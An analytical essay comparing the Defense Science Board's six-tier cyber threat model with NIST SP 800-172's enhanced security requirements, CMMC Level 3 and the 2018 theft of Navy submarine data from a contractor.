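# The Defense Science Board's Six Cyber Threat Tiers and the Enhanced Security Requirements of NIST SP 800-172

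## The six tiers of the 2013 report

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) ranks those who attack computer systems in six tiers, according to their skill and the money and people behind them. Attackers at the bottom run malicious code that other people wrote. At the top are a few states that can combine hacking with spies, bribery and physical access to the target. The Board had US military systems in mind, but the question of which attackers a defence can stop applies to any set of security rules. Special Publication 800-172, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, contains enhanced safeguards for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. These safeguards are aimed at skilled, well-resourced intruders, which NIST calls advanced persistent threats.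 NIST first issued the publication in February 2021 and replaced it with Revision 3 in May 2026.

The tiers rely on several terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system's software, hardware or setup that lets an outsider do things the owner never intended, such as read files or run programs. An exploit is code or a technique that uses the flaw. When a product's maker learns of a vulnerability, it usually issues an update called a patch to fix it, but each machine remains vulnerable until someone installs the patch. A known vulnerability is already public, usually with a patch available. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about or has not fixed when an attacker exploits it. A supply chain is the series of firms and steps that brings a product to its user and keeps it running, from design and manufacture through shipping to maintenance and updates. An attacker who gets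 into that chain can deliberately put a weakness into the product, which is called a created vulnerability.

The Defense Science Board is a federal advisory committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, which does not necessarily represent the department's official position. In May 2011 William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked it to find ways to measure and improve how well military systems would withstand cyber attack. A task force of 24 members spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings from the military, the intelligence agencies, industry, universities and the national laboratories. It finished gathering information in August 2012, so its findings describe conditions in that year.

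### The definitions

The task force divided attackers into three classes according to what they do with vulnerabilities, and split each class into two tiers. Tiers I and II mainly exploit known vulnerabilities. Tiers III and IV have the money and expertise to discover new ones. Tiers V and VI can create vulnerabilities, even in systems that are otherwise well protected. The table summarizes each tier's definition and includes the task force's example.

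| Tier | Who | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Practitioners who depend on others, often known as "script kiddies" | Run malicious code, delivery methods and attack plans that other people developed | Phishing |
| II | More experienced practitioners, often with a specific aim such as stealing financial data | Build their own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities | Spear-phishing |
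| III | Practitioners who steal personal and corporate data to sell to other criminals | Discover and use unknown malicious code, install rootkits, single out executives and key users | None |
| IV | Criminal or state teams of well-funded professionals | Discover new vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them | Flame; the malware behind Operation Buckshot Yankee |
| V | States | Tamper with commercial products during design, development or manufacture, or in the supply chain | Modified hardware inside the target system (for V and VI together) |
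| VI | States that can work at scale | Combine cyber means with all their military and intelligence means to reach a political, military or economic outcome | Project GUNMAN, the Soviet bugging of US embassy typewriters |

A phishing email comes from an unknown sender and carries malicious code. A spear-phishing email appears to come from someone the victim knows, and the better attempts impersonate a boss, a co-worker or a close friend. The rootkits of Tier III are programs that intercept traffic between applications and the operating system, or alter the core of the operating system, so that the intruder controls what the machine does. Flame was a large and complex piece of malware that became public in 2012. The task force put it in Tier IV because a well-funded professional team had most likely written it. Operation Buckshot Yankee was the Pentagon's response to a 2008 compromise of classified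 military networks that started when someone inserted an infected flash drive.

Tiers III and IV differ mostly in size. Attackers in both find new vulnerabilities, but those in Tier IV work in larger, well-organised teams, some of which belong to states. A Tier V state can insert malicious software or modified hardware at some point in a product's life and leave it there for later use. A Tier VI state can also send people to bribe, blackmail or get physically close to the target, and it has the resources to run many such operations at once. The Defense Science Board wrote that only a few countries had capabilities at Tiers V and VI, and named the United States, China and Russia.

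The task force also described a possible modern created vulnerability. The attacker takes an integrated circuit out of its packaging and puts a subversive die, the sliver of silicon that carries the circuit, into the same package. The chip behaves normally in qualification testing and in service until a trigger occurs, such as a particular input, a set of coordinates or an aircraft's velocity. It can then short the power supply and kill the processor, return wrong results for chosen inputs, or leak information. An attacker could secretly put one such chip in a single machine, or mix a batch into ordinary production at a factory abroad.

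A pyramid diagram in the report shows the nominal investment, in dollars, that an attacker needs to operate at each tier. The pyramid narrows toward the top because fewer attackers can afford each step. Tiers V and VI take billions of dollars and years of work. At the bottom, according to the task force, attack toolkits sold on web forums and the underground market for between $40 and $4,000, and almost anybody could use one to exploit a known vulnerability that the owner had not fixed. The security company Symantec counted nearly 5,000 new vulnerabilities in 2011 and more than 400 million variants of malware that tried to exploit them.

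### How higher-tier attackers behave

The definitions describe the most that an attacker can do, but the Defense Science Board observed that in practice higher-tier actors use the lowest-level method that will accomplish their objective. They hide among ordinary attacks and hold back their advanced techniques, which become much less useful once a victim has seen them. So a phishing email may come from a teenager or a foreign intelligence service, and the email alone does not show which. It is therefore necessary to distinguish the tier of the actor (the highest level an attacker can reach) from the tier of the method (the level of the technique in a given attack).

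Basic security has some effect even on attackers it cannot keep out. If the cheap methods fail, a capable attacker has to use a more expensive one and risk exposing it.

States can also use non-state groups as proxies, which gives middle-tier organisations higher-tier capabilities. The task force expected this especially in countries that separate the state from commercial and social life less strictly than the United States does, and it conceded that the practice blurs the boundaries between its tiers.

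The task force also acknowledged that almost any target would arguably fall to Tier VI methods given enough time. But each such operation is slow, complex and expensive, and a Tier VI actor is distinguished by having the funding, people and equipment to conduct many of them concurrently. This distinction is useful to a defence department with thousands of systems but less so to the owner of a single valuable one, because a state that can manage only one such operation may choose to use it against that system.

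### What defence can do at each level

The task force treated risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and found no credible way to reduce any of them to zero. It split each into two parts and matched each part with a response. Threat consists of an attacker's intent, which calls for deterrence, and capability, which calls for disruption. Defenders should protect against vulnerabilities inherent in a product and try to detect those an adversary has introduced. If the consequences of an attack are fixable, the owner restores the system; if they are fatal, the owner discards it. The task force used this breakdown to develop a different strategy for each pair of tiers.

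The Defense Science Board held that defensive measures can be enough against Tiers I and II when the defender carries them out properly. It recommended dividing the network into segments so that an infection in one does not reach the others, monitoring the whole network continuously, automating patches, and auditing each segment every 12 to 18 months. Old systems that no longer get patches should go into enclaves behind firewalls, and their owners should assume that somebody has already broken in. The aim was to eliminate low-tier attacks, which would reduce the "noise" on the network and free skilled staff to hunt for more capable intruders.

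Fixing known vulnerabilities does not help much against an attacker who has found a new one. For Tiers III and IV, the task force therefore wanted additional measures such as consequence management, which means planning for some attacks to succeed and trying to limit the damage. A system should be able to report that someone has penetrated it, keep its most important functions going by other means, and eventually return to a state its owner can trust.

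When successful intrusions come to light, forensic analysis often shows that the exploit had been in the system for a year or more. A sophisticated intruder may watch in real time as the owners try to remove them, counter those efforts, and regain access within minutes or hours. Restoring from a backup can also fail. Owners keep a "gold copy" of their operating software for this purpose, but they update it over the years, and a patient attacker's implant can migrate into it, so that restoring the system reinstalls the implant. Tools that check the code of a gold copy existed in 2012, and strategic fire control systems used them, but they took so much human labour that the task force doubted they could work across the whole department.

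The task force concluded that full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible and that deterrence had to be part of the strategy. It wanted assurance that US nuclear forces would still work after a full-spectrum attack. It also wanted to separate a small part of the conventional forces from everything else, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, so that the President would have a reliable way to strike back without nuclear weapons. By its rough estimate, better defences against low and mid-tier attackers would cost under $50 million a year and take 6 to 18 months, while protecting the deterrent forces would cost more than $500 million a year and take three to five years. The task force thought deterrence could work at the top tiers only because the attackers there were a few states with a lot to lose, and because the United States could be confident of identifying who was behind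 an attack that large. Deterrence would not work against terrorist groups and lone attackers, which was a further reason to defend properly against the lower tiers.

This strategy leaves a gap for contractors. The deterrent is meant for a catastrophic attack on the country, but the report opens with the "staggering losses" of weapon design information that adversaries had already taken from the department and its contractors. A President is unlikely to order a bomber strike over stolen design files, and a company cannot retaliate itself. The task force also said that its strategy removed the need to protect every military system against the most advanced threats, which it thought neither feasible nor affordable. A contractor that interests a Tier V or VI state is thus left with defence and recovery, which the task force judged insufficient at that level.

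### The evidence, and the metric that nobody had

The report's strongest evidence concerns the lowest tiers. The Defense Science Board reported that the Pentagon's red teams, which attack its own systems to test them, invariably penetrated military networks with Tier I and II methods, including tools that anyone can download from the internet. Small teams did this in a short time. The disruption was typically so great that organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion so that the forces taking part could train at all.

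Those results show that the military's defences in 2012 fell to the simplest methods available. They are much weaker evidence of how well good defences would work, because the networks had poor basic security and overworked administrators. The claim that defenders can stop Tiers I and II is qualified by "when properly executed", and the closest thing to a test of that condition was the experience of the large defence contractors.

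Advanced attacks hit a number of these companies in 2005. Gordon England, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, called in the chief executives of the biggest suppliers and set up a scheme for sharing information about attacks. The companies then appointed chief information security officers and adopted network standards, typically from NIST. They segmented their networks, monitored them around the clock, and audited each segment with penetration tests and compliance checks. The head of a segment that failed its audit had to present a correction plan to the chief executive and the board of directors.

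The companies could not block all mid and high-tier attacks, or even every low-tier one. They did make attacks much harder and more expensive, and they freed people to hunt for intruders inside the network. So even against Tiers I and II, the best-run networks the task force could point to, which worked to NIST-type standards, fell a little short of what it said defence could achieve. Read carefully, the claim would be that good practice stops most low-tier attacks and makes the rest more expensive.

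The report had almost no tests of top-tier attacks to draw on. Most war games and red teams used only low and mid-tier methods, and a recent National Security Agency exercise was one of the first to try anything more advanced. The case against full defence rests instead on complexity. Commercial operating systems had grown to nearly 50 million lines of code and complex chips to more than 2 billion transistors, and fully testing just one of them would take years with the best equipment. Even a test that finds weaknesses cannot prove that a system is secure. No inspection is therefore certain to find a well-made implant, but complexity is a weaker reason to think that an implant must succeed. The task force proposed building separate sensors into military systems to report odd behaviour, so that an attacker would have to subvert both the main system and the sensors without setting off an alarm.

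Lynn had asked for metrics, but after several months of looking at commercial, academic and government practice, the task force concluded that no available metric could directly determine or predict the security or resilience of a given system. One difficulty is that small changes can have very large effects. A few altered bits in a weapon's fire control system can make the weapon useless, while millions of altered bits elsewhere may do little. The Defense Science Board instead suggested tracking things that an organisation can observe, such as how many audits it has carried out and how long it takes to install a patch, detect an intruder or recover a system. It thought two years of such data would allow a first comparison between networks, and it warned that badly chosen metrics might do as much harm as having none.

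The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Defense Management* (2016) revisited methods of assessment and the question of how the Pentagon should set priorities for its cyber defence spending. Without a metric, any claim that a set of requirements holds up against attackers up to a certain tier is a judgement, which has to be based on how each safeguard would affect a particular attack method and on what happened in real attacks.

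### How good a yardstick the tiers make

Most analysis of cyber threats at the time described one incident after another, and the scale was an attempt at something more systematic. Rosenzweig (2013), a former policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, welcomed it for that reason in *Defense Science Board Report on Advanced Cyber Threats* and considered it one of the parts of the board's report with longer-term interest.

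The tiers rank both actors and methods, and the two rankings do not always agree. The definitions describe attackers and their resources, but several of the examples are techniques, so a phishing email counts as Tier I whoever sends it. The task force placed the Buckshot Yankee malware at Tier IV for its complexity. Yet the malware came in on a flash drive, and the task force blamed the breach on poor user practices and a lack of discipline at all levels of command. A properly enforced rule about flash drives might have stopped it.

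The criterion also changes from one tier to the next. Tiers I and II differ in whether attackers write their own tools, II and III in whether the flaw is public, and III and IV in the size of the team. Tier V begins where attackers can tamper with the product itself, and Tier VI where a state can add its other military and intelligence means and work at scale. An attacker may not rank the same on all of these criteria. A gifted individual might discover zero-days without a team, and a rich gang might buy all its tools from others. The Defense Science Board was also somewhat inconsistent about where the tiers fall. Its chapter on the threat describes the middle class as people who build tools for publicly known vulnerabilities as well as finding new ones. That description covers Tier II, although the report's summary places Tier II in the bottom class.

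Methods also move to lower tiers over time. The task force noted that low-tier actors can use very sophisticated tools once others have developed and exposed them. An exploit that took a professional team to find can end up in a cheap toolkit after it becomes public. A tier assigned to a method therefore needs a date, because it becomes outdated somewhat sooner than a tier assigned to an actor.

The dollar figures should be read with the same caution, because they are nominal prices of entry to a tier, not the cost of breaking into any particular system. The scale also leaves out intent, which the task force treated as a separate part of the threat. It was meant to help a defence department decide where to spend money on defence, where on recovery and where on deterrence, and the worst case its planners had in mind was weapons failing in a war. An attacker on a contractor's network may only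 need to copy documents, which recovery cannot undo.

The strongest part of the scale is its division of vulnerabilities into known, new and created, because each requires a different response. Defenders need to patch known vulnerabilities promptly and find ways to cope with new ones that have no patch yet. A created vulnerability gives the owner reason to distrust the product itself, including its maker's updates.

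### The 2017 report on deterrence

The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017), based on a two-year study, was entirely about deterrence, which the 2013 task force had reserved for the top two tiers. Its co-chairs, James Miller and James Gosler, expected that for at least the next decade, to about 2027, the offensive capabilities of the most capable adversaries would far exceed the ability of the United States to defend its critical infrastructure.

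The study distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by cost imposition. Denial lowers what an attacker can expect to gain, through better defences and systems that keep working under attack. It works on many adversaries at once and does not depend on knowing exactly who they are. Cost imposition raises the losses an attacker can expect, and it requires confident attribution and a believable threat. The Defense Science Board saw no prospect of denying Russia and China the ability to carry out a catastrophic cyber attack, partly because they can influence supply chains and exploit vulnerabilities at scale, so the United States had to rely heavily on cost imposition against them. The Board thought the country could and should deny Iran and North Korea that ability through defence, with the threat of retaliation as an addition. The study also brought back the separate strike forces of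 2013, now as a "thin line" of cyber, nuclear and conventional systems that could survive even an all-out attack.

The 2017 task force also partly addressed theft. It defined a category of "costly cyber intrusions", which leave data and systems intact but still harm the country, and included in it China's theft of American companies' intellectual property over at least ten years. Xi Jinping pledged in September 2015 to stop this theft, which had reportedly decreased but not ended. The Defense Science Board wanted the government to penalize those responsible, and judged that American efforts to deter cyber attacks had been largely reactive and ineffective. It did not call for the same response to ordinary cyber espionage, which the United States regards as legitimate and practises extensively. A foreign service's copying of weapon designs from a contractor's network could fall into either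 category. If it counts as espionage, the task force held that it "may or may not provoke a response beyond defensive measures".

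## SP 800-172 and the adversary it is written for

When a foreign intelligence service targets design files on a contractor's network, the government relies mostly on the contractor's own security, and sets the standard for that security in its contracts. Many of those files are controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to safeguard. NIST (2019) gave examples of CUI ranging from names and Social Security numbers to critical defence information.

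Agencies used to mark and protect such material inconsistently. Executive Order 13556 set up a single programme for it, and the National Archives now keeps an online registry of the categories. The government rates the harm from losing CUI as at least "moderate", meaning a serious adverse effect on an organisation's operations, assets or people. It also assumes that a file has the same value on a company's server as on a government one and should get similar protection.

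### The basic layer, and the theft that led to a second

SP 800-171 is NIST's basic set of security requirements for companies, universities and other outside organisations that hold CUI. The first version appeared in 2015 with 110 requirements, and by 2019 more than 60,000 defence contractors had to meet them. They cover ordinary security work, such as controlling who can log in, keeping audit records, managing changes to systems and responding to incidents. Their purpose is confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who should not see it. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) revised the requirements but kept that purpose.

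In its bulletin on the first edition of SP 800-172, NIST acknowledged that the basic requirements were "not designed to fully address high-end threats, such as the APT" (advanced persistent threat). NIST does not express this limit in tiers. The nearest equivalent is the Defense Science Board's view that properly executed basic defence can be enough against Tiers I and II but not against higher tiers.

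NIST wrote in February 2021 that a hack in 2018 had "directly inspired" its work on SP 800-172, but it did not name the hack. It was probably the theft of submarine data from a Navy contractor. Ron Ross, a NIST fellow and co-author of SP 800-172, discussed that theft at a conference, and according to C4ISRNET's *NIST’s Ron Ross on the state of cyber*, it spurred the government to revise its standards for contractors. The dates also fit, since NIST wrote its first draft of the enhanced requirements in the spring of 2019.

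Most of the public detail comes from *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, a June 2018 Washington Post story based on unnamed American officials. Hackers from a Guangdong division of China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency, broke into the contractor in January and February 2018. The officials did not name the company, which worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island. The 614 gigabytes the hackers took included signals and sensor data, information from submarine radio rooms about cryptographic systems, the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit, and material on Sea Dragon, a closely held project to put an existing weapon on an existing Navy platform. Ross compared the loss to losing the Air Force's stealth technology.

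All of this was on the contractor's unclassified network, although the officials said the material would be classified if combined. The rules for CUI do not handle this well, because officials decide document by document what needs protection, and a stolen collection can be worth much more than any file in it.

The theft also counts as espionage under the distinction the Defense Science Board drew in 2017. Michael Daniel, White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, told the Post that the United States had always made that distinction. Neither government thought Xi Jinping's 2015 pledge covered spying on military technology, so a contractor in this position could not expect the pledge to protect it.

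The Post did not report how the hackers got in. They worked for one of the three states that the Defense Science Board placed at Tiers V and VI, but the tier of their method is unknown, and they could have used something as simple as a spear-phishing email. The case that probably prompted SP 800-172 therefore shows what the requirements have to protect, but not which techniques they have to stop.

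### Which tiers count as an advanced persistent threat

*Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), the first edition of SP 800-172, defines the advanced persistent threat in terms that later documents repeat almost word for word. This threat is an adversary with the expertise and resources to create opportunities to reach its objectives through several kinds of attack, including cyber, physical and deceptive ones. The objectives include getting a foothold in an organisation's systems to steal information, undermining a mission or programme, and getting into position to do either later. The adversary pursues them repeatedly over a long time, adapts to the defenders' efforts, and is determined to keep up whatever level of interaction it needs.

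The definition does not mention tiers, and the two schemes use different criteria. The table matches each part of the definition to the tiers it fits best.

| Part of NIST's definition | Closest tiers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise and resources to create opportunities | IV to VI, and some of III | A stolen password is an opportunity too, so the attacker need not create a vulnerability |
| Cyber, physical and deceptive means | Deception from I; physical means mainly V and VI | The word "including" leaves open whether an attacker must have all of them |
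| Footholds for stealing information | III to VI | Tier III attackers already steal corporate data |
| Undermining a mission, or getting into position to do so | Mainly V and VI | Tier V states can leave a weakness in place for later use |
| Repeated, adaptive pursuit over a long time | None in particular | The tiers rank skill and resources, and persistence is neither |

On the most natural reading, the definition covers attackers from about Tier IV upward. A very capable Tier III gang that kept returning to the same victim might also qualify. A Tier II criminal would not, no matter how patient, because the attacker must have resources as well as determination.

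*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (SP 800-160, Volume 2, Revision 1), NIST's guide to building systems that keep working under attack, notes in a footnote that some sources define the advanced persistent threat as an adversary at Tier V or VI of the Defense Science Board's model, and in particular as a state. NIST's own definition covers any actor with the listed characteristics, including adversaries who subvert the supply chain to compromise components that later become part of the target system. This is a typical Tier V method.

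A vendor or official who says that SP 800-172 "addresses the APT" could therefore mean two very different things. On the narrow definition, they would be claiming that it defends against the United States, China and Russia at their most capable, which the Defense Science Board thought impossible. On NIST's broader definition, they would be right if the requirements helped against a well-funded Tier IV team. Lawyers who advise contractors also use the term broadly. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, associates it with states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which the Defense Science Board put only the first two at the top.

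The definition covers only the kind of adversary NIST had in mind. How well a safeguard works against that adversary depends on what the safeguard does.

### What the requirements do to an attacker

NIST derived the enhanced requirements from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. The requirements support three strategies. Penetration-resistant architecture means designing systems and procedures so that an attacker has few chances to break in and stay. Damage-limiting operations detect successful break-ins and contain the effects of both detected and undetected ones. Cyber resiliency is the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks.

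The second and third strategies start from the assumption that the first will sometimes fail. In all its work on cyber resiliency, NIST assumes that the adversary will breach the defences and establish a long-term presence. "The game is not lost after that initial penetration or breach," Ross said when the first draft came out. This approach is close to the consequence management that the Defense Science Board wanted for Tiers III and IV.

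Each requirement also carries a list of the effects it could have on an attacker, drawn from five:

- Redirect: steer the attack away from the real target, for example toward a fake one.
- Preclude: stop a step of the attack from happening or from having any effect.
- Impede: make the attacker spend more time and effort, or confine the attack to a smaller area.
- Limit: reduce the damage or shorten the time it lasts.
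- Expose: detect the attacker, or learn more about what the attacker is doing.

One requirement can have several effects. SP 800-172 lists preclude and impede for dual authorization, a rule that two qualified people must approve certain commands or changes. For awareness training it lists impede and expose, since a trained employee may ignore a malicious email or report it. These are NIST's judgements about potential effects, given without figures on how often attackers fail.

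The requirement for decoys shows how the parts fit together. It is numbered 03.13.08E in the final public draft of Revision 3, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025). An organisation must include components in its systems specifically to be attacked, so that it can detect, deflect and analyse the attacks. The draft's examples are honeypots, honeynets and deception nets. A honeypot is typically a computer that looks useful but does no real work, and a honeynet is a network of them. The organisation must also isolate its decoys to some extent, because malicious code that lands on one could otherwise spread to real systems. The draft assigns the requirement to damage-limiting operations and cyber resiliency, and lists its effects as "expose" and "limit".

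No employee has a reason to open a decoy, so any activity there is suspicious, whichever vulnerability the intruder used to get in. A decoy can therefore expose someone who arrived through a zero-day that no security product recognizes, which patching and virus scanning cannot do. The list omits Preclude because the intruder is normally already inside. It also omits Redirect, even though decoys are meant to draw attackers away from real systems. This odd omission suggests that the labels are a rough guide.

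Decoys also have limits. An employee who is spying may know which server is fake, and a program hidden in the software that manages the real files may not need to explore the network. The requirement sets no minimum number of decoys and no standard for how convincing they must be, so a company could comply with one badly disguised machine that a competent intruder would avoid.

### From 35 requirements to about 100

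NIST released the first public draft in June 2019 as SP 800-171B, with 32 enhanced requirements. The 2021 edition, renumbered SP 800-172, had 35. These fell into ten of the 14 families, with none for audit and accountability, maintenance, media protection, or physical protection.

NIST released the final Revision 3 of SP 800-172 on May 13, 2026, skipping Revisions 1 and 2 so that the number would match the current revision of SP 800-171. According to Wiley Rein, NIST added 80 requirements, withdrew 12 and significantly changed 12 others. The total is now 103, one more than in the September 2025 draft. Planning, system and services acquisition, and supply chain risk management are new, bringing the number of families to 17. NIST said the main additions cover access controls, network segmentation, asset management and supply chain practices.

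The number of requirements nearly tripled, but protection against the top tiers did not necessarily triple with it. Ross and Pillitteri sorted the draft's requirements into three types. By a count of their list, 54 strengthen something already in SP 800-171. Another 17 are controls from the government's standard set for moderate-impact federal systems that NIST had left out of SP 800-171. Only 31 have no direct counterpart in SP 800-171 or among those omitted controls. Some of the 17 are fairly ordinary engineering, such as validating input and handling errors safely, though these practices do remove flaws that a Tier III or IV attacker would otherwise find.

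Many of the 31 are more unusual. They include decoys, threat hunting (searching one's own network for intruders that existing safeguards have missed), software with diverse designs so that one exploit does not work everywhere, and system components that the organisation regularly discards and rebuilds so that an implant does not survive. Another is tainting, which means embedding hidden capabilities in information or systems to alert the owner when someone takes information out. Most of these are aimed at an attacker who has already got in, which is where the enhanced layer differs most from the basic one.

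NIST wrote in the draft that it had based the new requirements on the latest threat intelligence, data from actual cyber attacks, and a wider set of security objectives that added integrity and availability to confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the information, and availability means that people can use it when they need it. All three objectives already appeared in the 2021 edition, but its abstract mentioned only confidentiality.

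### What NIST leaves to others

According to the abstract of the final revision of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), the requirements still apply only when a federal agency selects them and puts them into a contract, grant or other agreement, and only for CUI associated with a critical program or high value asset. The Pentagon counts a program as critical if it makes the military considerably more capable and effective in its missions, or if it keeps an essential system useful for longer. NIST does not expect any agency to select all of the requirements. Ross said in 2019 that they would apply to only a small percentage of programs and assets.

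SP 800-172 gives the agency little help with these choices. It provides no guidance on which programs or assets are critical, or on the specific types of threats or attack scenarios that justify using the requirements (Ross et al., 2021). The 2025 draft has the same disclaimer. An agency that wanted to defend a project against Tier IV attackers could not look up the right subset of requirements. It is only advised to balance its selection among the three strategies and to seek as broad a range of effects as its mission allows.

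Many of the requirements also contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. For example, a requirement might oblige the contractor to repeat a test at some interval without fixing the interval. The 2021 edition left it to federal agencies to fill in the blanks, preferably after talking to the contractor. The 2025 draft adds that if no agency or group of agencies does so, the contractor must, which would let a company choose how strict its own obligation is.

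A contractor can also reduce the area that the enhanced requirements cover by putting the sensitive CUI on a few machines and isolating them with firewalls or physical separation. This saves money and is sensible security, because a small area is easier to watch. It also makes the boundary very important. Agencies may extend the requirements to machines outside the boundary that offer a direct path in, such as those the protected machines trust, but an attacker may find a path that neither the agency nor the contractor thought of.

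These gaps exist partly because NIST writes guidance for many agencies with different missions, and a fixed list would be too demanding for some and too weak for others. But they also mean that two contractors can truthfully say they follow SP 800-172 and have very different defences.

### CMMC Level 3

The largest user of the requirements is the Pentagon, through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' security at three levels. Level 1 consists of 15 basic safeguards. Level 2 consists of all the requirements in the second revision of SP 800-171, from 2020. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from the February 2021 edition of SP 800-172. The *CMMC Model* section of the Code of Federal Regulations lists these 24, with the Pentagon's own values filled in where SP 800-172 leaves blanks.

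A company must meet Level 3 when a contract requires it. The company must first have Level 2 certification and then pass an assessment by the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, a government body. Wiley Rein expected that Revision 3 would not affect Level 3 until the Pentagon completed further rulemaking. Other agencies, or the Pentagon in a particular contract, could require parts of Revision 3 sooner.

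In its 2025 draft, NIST withdrew nine of the 24 requirements that Level 3 uses, including one for controlling transfers of information between security domains and two on supply chain risk. NIST said it was removing outdated and redundant requirements, and some of the subject matter appears to continue under other numbers. A contractor preparing for both the draft and the version Level 3 uses still has to work from two different lists.

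The Pentagon's choices also affect which attackers Level 3 can handle. It filled in the blanks for several requirements that should help expose an intruder:

- A security operations center, the team that monitors the network, must work around the clock, though staff may be remote or on call.
- An incident response team must be able to deploy within 24 hours.
- Threat hunting must be ongoing at irregular intervals, or take place when there are signs of trouble.
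- Experts must carry out penetration tests, in which they try to break into the system, at least once a year and after major changes.

Twenty-four hours is a long time against the intruders the Defense Science Board described, who could counter defenders' efforts and regain access within minutes or hours. That is also a long time when the attacker only needs to copy files.

CMMC Level 3 omits 11 of the 35 requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. SP 800-172 lists nine elements as essential to dealing with the advanced persistent threat, and four of them are missing from Level 3: dual authorization for critical operations, limits on where data persists, regular rebuilding of systems from a trusted state, and deception. The other five, such as isolation of systems and a security operations center, have at least some counterpart in the 24 requirements that Level 3 includes.

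The missing measures can help even when nobody has detected the adversary. NIST pointed out in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* that this is true of many resiliency techniques, including deception and non-persistence (keeping components or data only as long as necessary). If staff rebuild a server from a trusted copy every week, they may remove an implant they never detected. Dual authorization also helps, because one stolen administrator's account is no longer enough. Without these measures, Level 3 depends more on people and tools noticing that something is wrong. NIST called implants that activate before a computer's operating system starts "extremely difficult to detect", so this dependence matters most at Tiers V and VI. Isolation and the rule that only known, authenticated devices may connect do help without detection, but an implant in an approved device is already past both.

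Cost may explain the omissions. Ross and colleagues accepted that some requirements could be too difficult or expensive for organisations to meet by themselves, and suggested outside service providers for tasks such as monitoring and threat hunting. Requiring a second administrator for every critical command burdens a small engineering company, and good decoys need someone to maintain them. A Level 3 certificate covers less than the publication does, and the difference has grown since Revision 3.

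### Requirements on paper

Security requirements protect against an attacker only if companies implement them. In the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the Pentagon acknowledged that until then it had relied on bidders' own statements that they met SP 800-171. Bidders had an incentive to claim compliance, and the department did not routinely make them prove it before awarding a contract. The enhanced requirements assume that a company already meets the basic ones, so a false or mistaken claim about SP 800-171 would undermine the enhanced requirements too.

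NIST knew that capacity was a problem as well as honesty, and acknowledged in 2019 that many contractors did not have the in-house resources to implement the enhanced requirements fully. It therefore indicated which tasks a company could outsource. Outsourcing can work well because a specialist firm that monitors many networks will see more attacks than a small manufacturer would. But it also gives another company access to the network, and an attacker who compromises that company may reach several contractors at once.

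The Pentagon has only a partial view of its smaller suppliers. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* gives an average of about 8,309 known subcontractors for fiscal years 2018 to 2021, against about 212,657 prime contractors. Primes are unlikely to outnumber subcontractors by 25 to one, so the department probably does not know about many of the companies further down the supply chain. CMMC requirements pass to every subcontractor that handles CUI, which should improve the department's view. C4ISRNET described the victim of the 2018 theft as a subcontractor. When its interviewer asked whether the updated standards would set requirements for the supply chain, where smaller companies are often more vulnerable, Ross said they would not. He thought the ultimate solution was to protect the information wherever it went, and said "somebody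 is going to have to pay for that".

An outside assessment is much better evidence than a company's own statement, but it has limits. An assessor can confirm that a security operations center exists, that it has staff at night and that it received an alert during a test. These checks don't show whether the staff would recognize a careful foreign intruder. The assessment also describes the company only on the days of the visit, while an attacker can choose any day in the following years. In 2012, Pentagon red teams easily broke into military networks even though the military had plenty of security rules.

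### Testing the requirements against an attack

The Defense Science Board found no metric that could predict the security of a system, and NIST's labels do not provide one. The remaining option is to break a real attack into steps and check whether a requirement would have precluded each step, made it harder, limited its damage or exposed it. Redirect, NIST's fifth effect, does not need a separate check because an attacker diverted to a decoy does less damage or gives himself away.

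Precluding a step ends the attack only if the attacker had no way around that step. Impeding a step does not end the attack by itself, although it may give someone time to notice. Exposing the attack helps if it happens early enough, which for weapon designs means before the files have left the network. An alarm on the second day of a month-long theft would limit the loss, but one a week after the last file had gone would only help the investigators.

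On this basis, a set of requirements defends against a tier if it usually stops attacks that use that tier's method, or catches them before the protected information is lost. This definition is based on the method because stopping a Tier VI state's phishing email would not show that the requirements can withstand the state, which can try again with a better method. "Usually" is necessary because even the best-run contractors that the Defense Science Board described did not stop every low-tier attack.

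Suppose a Tier II criminal sends an engineer a spear-phishing email with a link to a fake login page. Level 3 training, which includes practical exercises, makes the engineer less likely to fall for it and more likely to report it to the security team. If the engineer does enter a password, the criminal should still be unable to use it from their own computer, because a device must be known and authenticated before it connects. The criminal might then persuade the engineer to run a program on a company machine. In that case, isolation limits which files the program can reach, and the monitoring team may notice an unfamiliar program sending data out. Several safeguards would have to fail before the CUI left the network, so the requirements defend against this method if the company has carried them out.

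The same procedure is less reliable for more complicated attacks, because anyone who already knows how an attack worked can search a hundred requirements and nearly always find one that would have helped. A fair test is whether a company that followed the requirement without knowing about the attack in advance would have done what mattered. Requirements with blanks need particular care. A rule to hunt for threats might have caught an intruder, but only if the hunters looked at the right machine, which the rule doesn't specify.

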